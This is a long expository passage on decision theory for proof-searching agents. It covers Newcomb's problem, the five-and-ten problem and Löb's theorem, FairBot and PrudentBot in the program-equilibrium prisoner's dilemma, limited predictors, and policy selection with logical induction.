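1. The agent looks for a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If there were one, the agent would take both boxes, the predictor would have forecast this, and the agent would get $1,000. The proof would have a false conclusion, so in a sound system it cannot exist. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000.
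2. It looks for a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. This can't exist either, for the same reason.
3. It looks for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The text of `newcomb` is enough to provide one. If `agent()` returns "one box", then so does the forecast, the predictor fills the opaque box, and the program returns $1,000,000. The agent takes one box.

The agent can rely on the first proof it finds, because finding the proof makes it take the action that the proof is about. The "if" part of the proven statement is then true, so the agent must receive the payoff in the "then" part.

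Nobody has to tell this agent which parts of its environment depend on its choice. For example, if the predictor uses a translation of the agent into another programming language, the agent can use a proof that the two programs always agree as a step in its proof about payoffs. The agent also refuses to pay in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail problem with the virus, because it first looks for a proof that it loses nothing and finds one for refusing.

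No real computer can run the algorithm as written, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. The definition relies on a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program will stop. A real agent has to limit its search time. According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, such an agent still one-boxes if the limit is high enough, though a predictor with less computing time than the agent could not run the whole search to make its forecast. Chance also complicates the search, because the agent needs a proof that an action leads to a definite outcome.

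### The five-and-ten problem

Checking the highest payoff first turns out to be essential. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a similar agent that goes wrong in about the easiest choice imaginable. It can take a $5 note or a $10 note, it wants as much money as possible, and the environment program simply returns whatever amount it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of this form, where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10:

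If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y.

The agent searches for a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10 it gets y dollars. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it looks as if no such proof could exist.

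The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, answering a question that Leon Henkin had raised in 1952, as Bailitis (2024) notes. It holds for Peano arithmetic and for stronger systems:

Löb's theorem: if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. This holds even if everything the system proves is true. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If a system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

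The proof of the theorem uses a sentence C, constructed to be equivalent to "if C is provable, then P". Suppose C is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that C is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This reasoning shows that if C is provable, then P, which is equivalent to C, so the system has proved C. Since C is provable, P follows. An article in Inference points out that the argument has the same structure as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog" seems to prove that he was.

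In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement that taking the $5 yields x = 5 and taking the $10 yields y = 0.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this from the text of the two programs.
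4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains the trap by reducing the agent's rule to "take the $5 if you can prove that you will take the $5". By Löb's theorem, an agent with enough time to search will prove that it will take the $5.

Each step is valid and P is true, so the agent has made no logical mistake that it could correct by thinking for longer. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious".

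This agent is lopsided because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a fairer agent. For each action, that agent checks possible payoffs in some order until it can prove that the action yields one of them. It then takes the action with the highest payoff found. It can still fail if it knows its own search order. Suppose it checks $5 first for the $5 note and $0 first for the $10 note. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove that taking the $10 yields $0, and it would stop there and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the $10, so it takes the $5. If it checks $10 first for both notes, it takes the $10.

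An agent can also find a spurious proof first by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an environment that does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A non-spurious proof that the $10 is better has to work through that calculation, but a spurious proof in favour of the $5 can skip it and may be much shorter. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could then choose the $5.

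### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known repair, which Slepnev credits to Vladimir Nesov, is called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. That would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists in a sound system, and the agent goes on to its ordinary search.

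Slepnev shows that an agent with this rule one-boxes. The agent can prove from the text of the environment that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If it could also prove that one-boxing yields $42, it could prove that it won't one-box, since one-boxing can't yield two different amounts. But the rule would make it one-box as soon as it could prove this, and the system would have proved something false. The agent can therefore prove only the correct payoffs, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

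The rule has several drawbacks. It prevents the agent from knowing what it will do, which Benson-Tilsen describes as the agent sabotaging its own self-knowledge. Nobody knows whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. Slepnev's version also needs a halting oracle. If the axioms were unsound, the agent might do something disastrous because it had "proved" that it never would.

Benson-Tilsen proves that some form of this rule is unavoidable for his class of agents. An agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs is sure to choose the best action only if, for every action, it first checks whether it can prove that the action yields some payoff at least as high as any it could get. The algorithm for Newcomb's problem does this by starting at $1,001,000. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action yields $1,001,000,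 and so it would take that action. Starting with the highest payoff therefore has the same effect as playing chicken, but the agent has to know the highest payoff in advance.

Slepnev's readers suggested other repairs. One was to ignore a statement about an action if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that the agent won't take the action. Slepnev answered that this repair would fail if somebody altered the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another suggestion was to accept only statements that the agent can prove without looking at its own code, as it can for the correct payoffs in `newcomb`. But an agent in the real world doesn't receive a description that separates its own code from everything else. It has to discover which parts of the world are copies of itself, which requires knowing its own code.

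Another repair makes every action slightly uncertain. Suppose each call to the agent in `newcomb` has a one-in-a-million chance of returning a random action, and the agent otherwise takes both boxes. If the two calls err independently, the forecast was almost certainly "two boxes" even when the second call returns "one box". One-boxing then seems to be worth about 50 cents, so the agent takes both boxes, as under CDT. If the two calls always make the same errors, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. The repair gives Slepnev's answer only if the agent and the predictor's copy make the same random errors, which he considers unrealistic for separate agents.

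The simplest solution is to replace proofs about the agent's own output with program search. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a similar method would value every action correctly in his problems. He still uses proofs because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, whereas program search needs somebody to mark where the policy goes.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

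The agent goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem because of Löb's theorem, but the theorem can also help two programs that read each other. Suppose two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its player gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

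The economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Moshe Tennenholtz reached the same result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because a player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1 instead of 2.

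This cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a comment that has no effect on what the program does, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in a branch of mathematical logic, so even the two original versions would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate every one. Simulation isn't a straightforward solution either, because of the endless chain described earlier.

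### FairBot and other modal agents

FairBot, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse in detail, ignores how the other program is written:

FairBot: cooperate if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot; otherwise defect.

If the axioms are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other if their proof searches are long enough, but this is harder to see. Each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

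Both programs cooperate, as Slepnev was the first to prove. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' text. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The argument works for cooperation because FairBot's programmer made it require a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If two programs instead defected when they found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that both defect.

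FairBots written in different languages cooperate with each other, and so do some that use different axioms. One may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, as long as both can carry out the shared argument. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have defected and got 3.

PrudentBot takes that opportunity. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot, having found no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. PrudentBot therefore adds that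 assumption as an axiom for the second test.

The table shows what the player who submits the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the worry that it is unkind to exploit CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Someone has a cold, and the virus could mutate and make her much sicker but almost certainly won't, so in a sense it cooperates. She could cooperate in return by going out and infecting her friends, but hardly anyone thinks she owes the virus this. The example shows that we owe nothing to many things that behave like CooperateBot, though it gives no reason to exploit one to which we do owe something.

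FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which means their actions depend only on what can be proved about how the other program acts against them and against simpler programs. The name comes from modal logic, which can treat "it is provable that" as an operator. Using this logic, LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that efficiently calculates what any two modal agents will do, even though the agents themselves would need an oracle to run.

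Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can reach mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. To do what PrudentBot does, a modal agent therefore needs a test like the one involving DefectBot. They also looked for a sense in which some modal agent is the best, and ran into several obstacles. This is difficult because an opponent might cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, and FairBot would then get 2 while PrudentBot got 1.

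### Cooperation with a finite search

Critch's contribution is to remove the oracle. His FairBot has a parameter k and looks only for proofs of up to about k characters. For this he needed a version of Löb's theorem in which the length of proofs is limited. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and f(k) a limit on length:

By bounded Löb's theorem, if a system can prove, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true", then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

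If the system can check proofs efficiently, the limit f(k) has to grow faster than the number of digits in k. For two copies of FairBot, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate when both have the parameter k, and f(k) is k. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof within its limit, so the condition holds and both cooperate above the threshold.

This works because a single proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular value only requires writing in that number, and even a billion takes only ten digits. The length of the resulting proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit, so the proof fits once k is large enough. Below that threshold, the searches may fail, and the programs then defect.

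Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and its limit on proof length must be higher for longer opponents. Under his assumptions about efficient proof checking, raising the limit by seven times the square of the opponent's length would be enough. Any two such programs cooperate if their parameters are large enough.

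A finite search can still be too long to finish, since 50 symbols can form about 10^1,699 different texts of 1,000 characters. A bounded agent would need a good method of finding proofs, or an opponent that supplied the proof. Critch's theorem removes the need for an oracle, but a program that can't find the proof in time will defect, even if its opponent would cooperate.

### What this leaves open for FDT

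A causal decision theorist can accept all these theorems. CDT's criterion favours submitting FairBot to play against FairBot, just as it favours installing a one-boxing program before the predictor examines it. But a program that used CDT when its turn came would defect. Critch points out that each program benefits from being read by its opponent, and that this reading happens before the program cooperates.

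FairBot looks for a proof about what the other program does. It never evaluates what would happen if it defected, so it doesn't use logical counterfactuals. The same approach works in Newcomb's problem, which Barasz and colleagues consider analogous to a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove that the agent will take only that box, and the agent takes only that box if it can prove that the box is full. The argument for two FairBots then shows that the box is full and the agent takes it alone. However, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind because its programmer wrote it to, not because it worked out that this was best.

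FDT is supposed to work that out, but someone must first put the right arrows in its graph. In Altair's account of timeless decision theory, the agent receives a graph at the start. When the agent can see the predictor's code, proof search can supply the missing information, because a proof that the forecast matches the agent's output establishes the link an arrow would represent. Proof search also partly answers MacAskill's question about when two processes compute the same function, since a proof that their outputs always match is enough.

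But an "if" statement can be provable even when the outcome doesn't depend on the action. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that can return High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and that always returns Low. Suppose we use the search to find what the program should have returned. We can prove that it doesn't return Medium, so we can also prove that if it returns Medium, it gets 3. If the search tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium. An agent that uses the search to choose its own action avoids this error, because it would take whatever action the search recommended. But a theory of rational choice should also be able to assess other agents, and the search can give nonsensical recommendations for them.

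FDT also has trouble with opponents that only partly resemble the agent. Suppose that 80 per cent of the time an opponent makes the same move as the agent, and otherwise it does the opposite. FDT's graph should then have arrows to the opponent's move from both the agent's function and a source of chance. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to find such arrows, especially when the opponent relies on a rough model of the agent and never refers to its code. They are also unsure whether it makes sense to ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something else.

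They and Benson-Tilsen see more promise in a theory of logical uncertainty, which would solve Dai's open problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. An agent that knows its own code but not its output could then give both one-boxing and two-boxing a probability above zero, and could suppose either one without contradicting anything it knew. This suits a bounded agent, which is uncertain about the result of its own deliberation. But if the agent simply conditions on each possible output, it can mistake correlation for dependence, as the agent with the cosmic rays does.

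## Predictors with less computing power than the agent

A program that searches for proofs can take a very long time to choose, and a predictor that runs the same program needs as many steps to find out what it will do. But the predictor has to fill the boxes before the agent chooses, so it can't wait indefinitely. In the limited predictor problem, it runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program returns a choice in that time, the predictor uses it as the forecast. Otherwise the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent itself has no deadline. In the `newcomb` program, only the line that sets the forecast changes:

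```
    forecast = run(policy, steps=N) or "two boxes"
```

The payoff now depends on how long the agent takes to decide as well as on what it decides.

| | Returns a choice within N steps | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that one-boxes after more than N steps gets nothing, which is less than any two-boxer gets. Once an agent knows it has used more than N steps, it also knows the opaque box is empty, and under all three theories it should take both boxes.

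### Choosing how long to think

A one-line program that returns "one box" earns the million. The problem is harder for a general-purpose program, which receives the text of a decision problem and has to work out what to do. If it takes too long to decide whether to one-box, one-boxing stops being worthwhile.

Such a program has to control its own running time. It can do this by counting the steps it has taken. It searches for a proof of a statement with this form:

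If the agent returns a and takes fewer than t steps, the payoff is u.

When the agent finds such a proof for a high enough payoff, it returns a before step t, which makes both conditions true. A program could control its memory use, or whether it runs for an even number of steps, in the same way. In some problems it would do best to waste time. The limited predictor problem is simpler because returning the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff.

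Mentioning the running time can matter, even though the time limit would enter into any correct proof anyway. An agent may be able to prove something without being able to prove that it will find the proof in time, so the statement may have a much longer proof without the time condition.

Whether a proof-search agent succeeds depends on N and whether the agent has a halting oracle. The problem is easy with an oracle, because Slepnev's agent passes its proof searches to the oracle, which answers instantly, and the agent takes only a few steps of its own. If N is larger than that number of steps and the predictor can use the oracle too, the oracle confirms that the forecast matches the choice, and the agent one-boxes.

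Without an oracle, an agent that checks every possible proof in order of length can fail no matter how large N is. Suppose N is algorithmically random, meaning no description of it is much shorter than the number itself. The predictor's program must contain N, and any proof about the predictor must quote that program. If the proof is c binary digits longer than N, the agent must check about 2^c × N shorter texts before reaching it, and by then the predictor has stopped. Doubling N doesn't help, because it adds a digit to the proof and doubles the search.

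For example, a predictor that runs a billion steps a second for an hour has an N of about 3.6 trillion. A typical number of that size takes 42 binary digits to write. If the rest of the proof took only 100 more digits, the search would need about 10^30 times as many steps as the predictor runs.

The agent can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition. Let L be the length of the proof it needs, and g(L) the most steps it could take to find that proof and act on it. The agent one-boxes correctly whenever N is greater than g(L). In one version of the algorithm, g(L) is doubly exponential, roughly 10^(10^L). If L is 100, an N of 10^(10^(10^10)) is large enough and can be defined in a few characters. No physical predictor could run for that many steps, so this result shows only that the problem is solvable in principle. The failure for random N also has limited scope, because it applies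 to agents that check proofs exhaustively.

### Time limits and the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A predictor that could forecast any program's choice would apparently have to determine this first, so the halting problem may seem to rule out reliable predictors.

Turing's result is about programs that may run forever. If the agent has to choose within T steps, a predictor can run its program for T steps and read its output. The limited predictor doesn't need to determine whether the agent ever stops, because it forecasts two-boxing for every program still running after N steps. Finite memory also makes halting decidable. A program with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. With only 100 bits, the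 predictor might have to wait for about 10^30 steps.

An agent with more time than the predictor can still prove it wrong by running the predictor's program and doing the opposite of what it forecasts. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs out of time before it can finish simulating this agent, so it forecasts two-boxing. The agent then takes one box and gets nothing, so an agent that wants money has no reason to behave this way.

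*Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves a related limit for predictors that guess the output of an environment too complex for them to simulate. In general, no such predictor can do roughly as well as every other program with the same limit on its running time. It can still be very good at forecasting some agents.

### Agent simulates predictor

A predictor doesn't have to run the agent's program to forecast its choice. It might understand in outline how the program works, as a person can see that a loop will never end without following each turn of it. Drescher, who devised the transparent boxes, used this possibility in a problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor is good at reasoning about programs. The trouble arises as follows:

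1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out what it forecast.
2. The forecast is now a known fact. Whatever it was, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.
3. The agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor works out in advance that the agent will go through these steps, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. If it had been too slow to run the predictor's program, it might have one-boxed and received $1,000,000.

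The predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes, so the events are consistent. The problem is about how the agent should reason. It can seem contradictory because we let the forecast depend on the agent's choice when we ask what the predictor does, but treat the forecast as fixed when we ask what the agent does.

Computing the forecast has the same effect on the agent as looking into a transparent box, except that the agent deduces the forecast from program texts it had from the start. To one-box, it would have to ignore a mathematical fact it had calculated, just as an updateless agent ignores an observation when choosing its policy.

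### Two formal versions

Whether a proof-search agent falls into this trap depends on which axioms each side uses. The proof-search agents above use Peano arithmetic (PA). Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is a stronger system in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their proofs. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true. PA can't prove this about itself or about ZFC.

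In both versions, the agent checks payoffs from highest to lowest, as before. Only one side limits the length of the proofs it searches.

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | PA proofs of any length |
| Predictor searches | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length |

The agent in the first column succeeds because ZFC has a short proof of this statement:

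The agent one-boxes if and only if PA can prove that it one-boxes.

ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so it can prove that if PA proves the agent one-boxes, the agent does. Conversely, the agent's search has a limit, so it eventually stops. If it returns "one box", PA can prove this by writing out every step of the run. That proof would be extremely long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists. The predictor fills the box when it finds a PA proof of one-boxing, so the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It can't prove that either action yields more, or that two-boxing yields as much. It therefore takes one box, and the predictor, which has no time limit, finds a proof of this and puts in the million.

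With the systems exchanged, the predictor's search is the one certain to stop, so PA can prove what the forecast is by tracing that search to its end. If the forecast is one-boxing, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for that payoff first, so it takes both. If the forecast is two-boxing, the best result PA can prove is that taking both yields $1,000, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes in either case, so the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

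The agent in the second version can't prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will forecast one-boxing, because the predictor's limited search is too short to follow the agent's run, and PA can't rule out that ZFC proves something false. In the first version, the predictor could follow the agent's whole run, and ZFC could rule out a false PA proof that the agent two-boxes.

The agent's reasoning is lopsided, even if its doubts about the predictor arguably justify taking both boxes. It proves that one-boxing would yield nothing and finds no proof that one-boxing would yield a million, although it never one-boxes and so never tests either statement.

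### Deciding before simulating the predictor

The agent might avoid the trap by choosing before it works out the forecast. If the agent uses only a small part of its available time, the predictor can follow its reasoning. The agent might find a quick proof that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and then act on that proof immediately.

The forum post *Predictable Exploration* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. Suppose the predictor has a million steps and the agent has a billion. An agent that stopped after a thousand steps could reason that if it one-boxes now, the predictor can find a short proof that it does. It would get the million dollars without having to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound.

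An agent that always stopped after a thousand steps would do badly in problems that reward careful thought. To stop early only when this helps, an agent must be able to prove, at the moment it stops, both that the predictor can still foresee its choice and that the predictor's forecasts are reliable. It has to be early in its reasoning to prove the first but late to prove the second. According to *Predictable Exploration*, a proof-search agent is very unlikely to be able to prove both at once, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

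Another idea is to let proofs refer to their own length. An agent might prove that any choice it bases on a proof of more than a million characters will earn it at most $1,000. It should then use a shorter proof. Finding a longer one does no harm if the agent can ignore it, but the proof-search algorithm can't, because it acts on the first suitable proof it finds.

### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

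A probability can express partial confidence in a statement that has not been proved or refuted. Logical induction is a method for assigning such probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader that runs within a certain time limit can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

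For example, a share in "the billionth digit of pi is 7" should cost about 10 cents once the traders have found no pattern in the digits that they can exploit. When somebody computes the digit, the price goes to $1 if it is 7 and to $0 if it isn't. The longer the market runs, the more information its prices reflect, and traders can come to rely on a stronger proof system based on that system's record.

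Using these probabilities in EDT's formula is not enough to make an agent one-box. Suppose the predictor puts an amount of money in the opaque box proportional to its probability that the agent will one-box, and the agent occasionally explores, meaning it takes a random action to find out what happens. If the agent usually one-boxes, the predictor might be 99 per cent sure of it and put in $990,000. The weaker predictor can't foresee on which rounds the agent will explore, so when the agent two-boxes on one of those rounds, it finds the same $990,000 and takes $991,000. It learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and begins to two-box. The predictor then lowers its probability and puts in perhaps $10,000, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing would. The agent learned this from rounds on which the predictor couldn't foresee the two-boxing, so its estimate leaves out the money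 it loses by two-boxing predictably.

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes splitting the decision into two stages. (The name is the forum name of Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*.) The agent will eventually run its market for n rounds, but it stops first at a much earlier round f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that can run a million rounds would stop after 20. The two stages are:

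At round f(n): choose the policy p with the highest E[U | policy = p]

At round n: take the action that p gives for the market's latest prices

A policy here is a program that takes the later prices as its input. Two examples are "take whichever action now has the highest expected utility" and "one-box whatever the prices are". The agent explores at the first stage by occasionally choosing a random policy, so a predictor with more than f(n) rounds can predict the exploration too.

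In "agent simulates predictor", the predictor runs for fewer rounds than the agent, but enough to see which policy the agent chose at round f(n). When it chooses, the agent doesn't know the forecast and expects it to match its policy. If the money in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence that the agent will one-box, the best policy is always to one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure of one-boxing, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time. This earns just under $50 more on average than always one-boxing, for the same reason that randomising earns more under the threshold rule discussed above.

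The two-stage agent also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, because it learns from exploration what each note is worth. It refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

### How early is early enough

The method works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right time. If it chooses too late, it already knows the forecast, and if it chooses too early, its beliefs may be nonsense. Suppose the agent has a million rounds and the predictor has 10,000. Choosing after 1,000 rounds might work, but the agent would then fail against a predictor that had only 500. Choosing after 20 rounds would leave both predictors time to respond, but the market might not yet have learned that predictors tend to be right.

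Counterfactual mugging shows the same trade-off without a race between computers. Suppose a predictor has worked out some distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid in the odd case. Before the agent knows the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that chooses its policy then will pay, but one that first works out that the digit is odd has nothing to gain by paying. The agent therefore has to choose its policy earlier when the digit is easier to compute.

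In another of abramdemski's examples, somebody builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent finds planting a nuisance but prefers it to never having existed. To choose a policy of planting, it has to decide before it knows that it exists. That may be impossible if its axioms include facts about itself.

Making f(n) grow more slowly covers more cases, but the agent then takes longer to learn sensible policies. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The agent can't rely on finding these problems at the very beginning and deciding then how to treat them, because a market that has only just started can't identify them reliably.

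A reader suggested adding an earlier stage to choose how the next stage should choose. Martín Soto, another reader, replied that more stages don't remove the trade-off: the agent must learn enough that its beliefs aren't too chaotic, but not so much that it knows the forecast. No general rule can tell the agent when to stop learning unless the agent already knows which facts it would be better off ignoring. This seems right as an objection to a universal rule, though a designer who knows roughly how fast the predictors are could still choose a reasonable f. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the later agent defers to an earlier one that hasn't thought through every situation.

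In a problem called Troll Bridge, choosing earlier probably doesn't help at all. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, in which case the agent gets 0. Crossing deliberately is therefore safe and best, but the following argument seems to persuade the agent otherwise:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that if it crosses, it gets 0.
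2. It will then cross only when exploring.
3. So if it crosses, it is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and it gets 0.
4. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

The market at that round eventually finds this proof, however slowly f(n) grows, and the agent then stops crossing except when it explores. abramdemski had not checked the argument in detail. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted it, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth was determined to cross. abramdemski answered that the proof would drive such a trader out of the market, at least if prices jump as soon as a statement has a proof, but agreed that this needed checking.

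### Asymptotic decision theory

Policy selection relies on the agent's early ignorance to link its policy with the forecast. Asymptotic decision theory represents the link directly, by considering several descriptions of the environment, which *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls embedders. An embedder is a program that takes an agent as input and returns a payoff. It is much like Env in program search, except that the agent has a list of embedders and doesn't know which is correct.

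The agent also has a list of simple strategies, such as "always one-box" and "always two-box". On each round, it does the following:

1. It puts itself into each embedder and uses logical induction to estimate the payoff. It discards any embedder whose estimate doesn't match the payoff it expects from the real environment. The margin of error it allows shrinks towards zero over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much an agent that picked the best strategy for that embedder would get.
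3. It acts on the embedder that promises the most, using the strategy that looks best there.

If the payoff is lower than that embedder promised, the embedder is less likely to survive the next round.

In "agent simulates predictor", the correct embedder uses the same strategy for the agent's choice and for the predictor's forecast. "Always one-box" therefore gets $1,000,000 and "always two-box" gets $1,000. An agent using this embedder learns to one-box and doesn't need random actions to find out what it would get by two-boxing.

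This partly answers the complaint that program search assumes a known environment, since the agent can reject descriptions that don't fit its experience. But someone still has to put the right description on the list, which has to be finite. Suppose the list were infinite and included, for every number k, an embedder in which a button gives electric shocks the first k times and a reward every time after that. However many shocks the agent had received, there would still be an embedder in which the next press brought a reward, so the agent would keep pressing.

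The theory also treats each choice separately, so it doesn't handle plans that take several steps, and an agent that follows it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. Researchers set the theory aside for some time because they thought two such agents would crash in the game of chicken, where each driver must swerve or go straight. The writeup argues that they had confused an agent that considers one embedder with one that considers three.

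More seriously, the original paper claimed to prove that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the writeup gives a counterexample. A predictor works out which of two boxes this particular agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values it at $10. The agent keeps calculating that the box it left would have been better, so it takes each about half the time and averages about $5. Always taking the plain box would have averaged about $500. The writeup tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the agent would never gain by being mistaken about its environment, but whether the theorem then holds is still an open question.

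### Whether the problem is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* argues that Agent Simulates Predictor is unfair by this definition, because two agents that would make the same choice can get different forecasts if one is too complex for the predictor to understand.

The limited predictor problem is easier to defend. Two programs that return the same answer after the same number of steps always get the same payoff, so the problem is fair if we count an agent's running time as part of its behaviour. In the versions with proofs, the payoff also depends on whether there is a short proof of what the agent does, which can differ between two programs that behave identically.

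Several people who replied to the question disagreed that such a problem is unfair. One proposed that a problem is fair if it captures something about real situations, and thought this one captures something about bargaining. The questioner replied that real situations can be unfair too, as in games where being too clever gives the other players a reason to eliminate you.

In another reply, the writer concedes that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. They had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless agents: one-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. "Agent simulates predictor" doesn't fit any of these, and the writer hadn't found a satisfactory class made up of ordinary programs.

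Another argument that the problem is fair involves a long series of these problems and a predictor that uses logical induction. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's code, and the payoff will then depend only on the policy. This is a good reason to call the series fair, but it doesn't directly cover an agent that meets the predictor only once.

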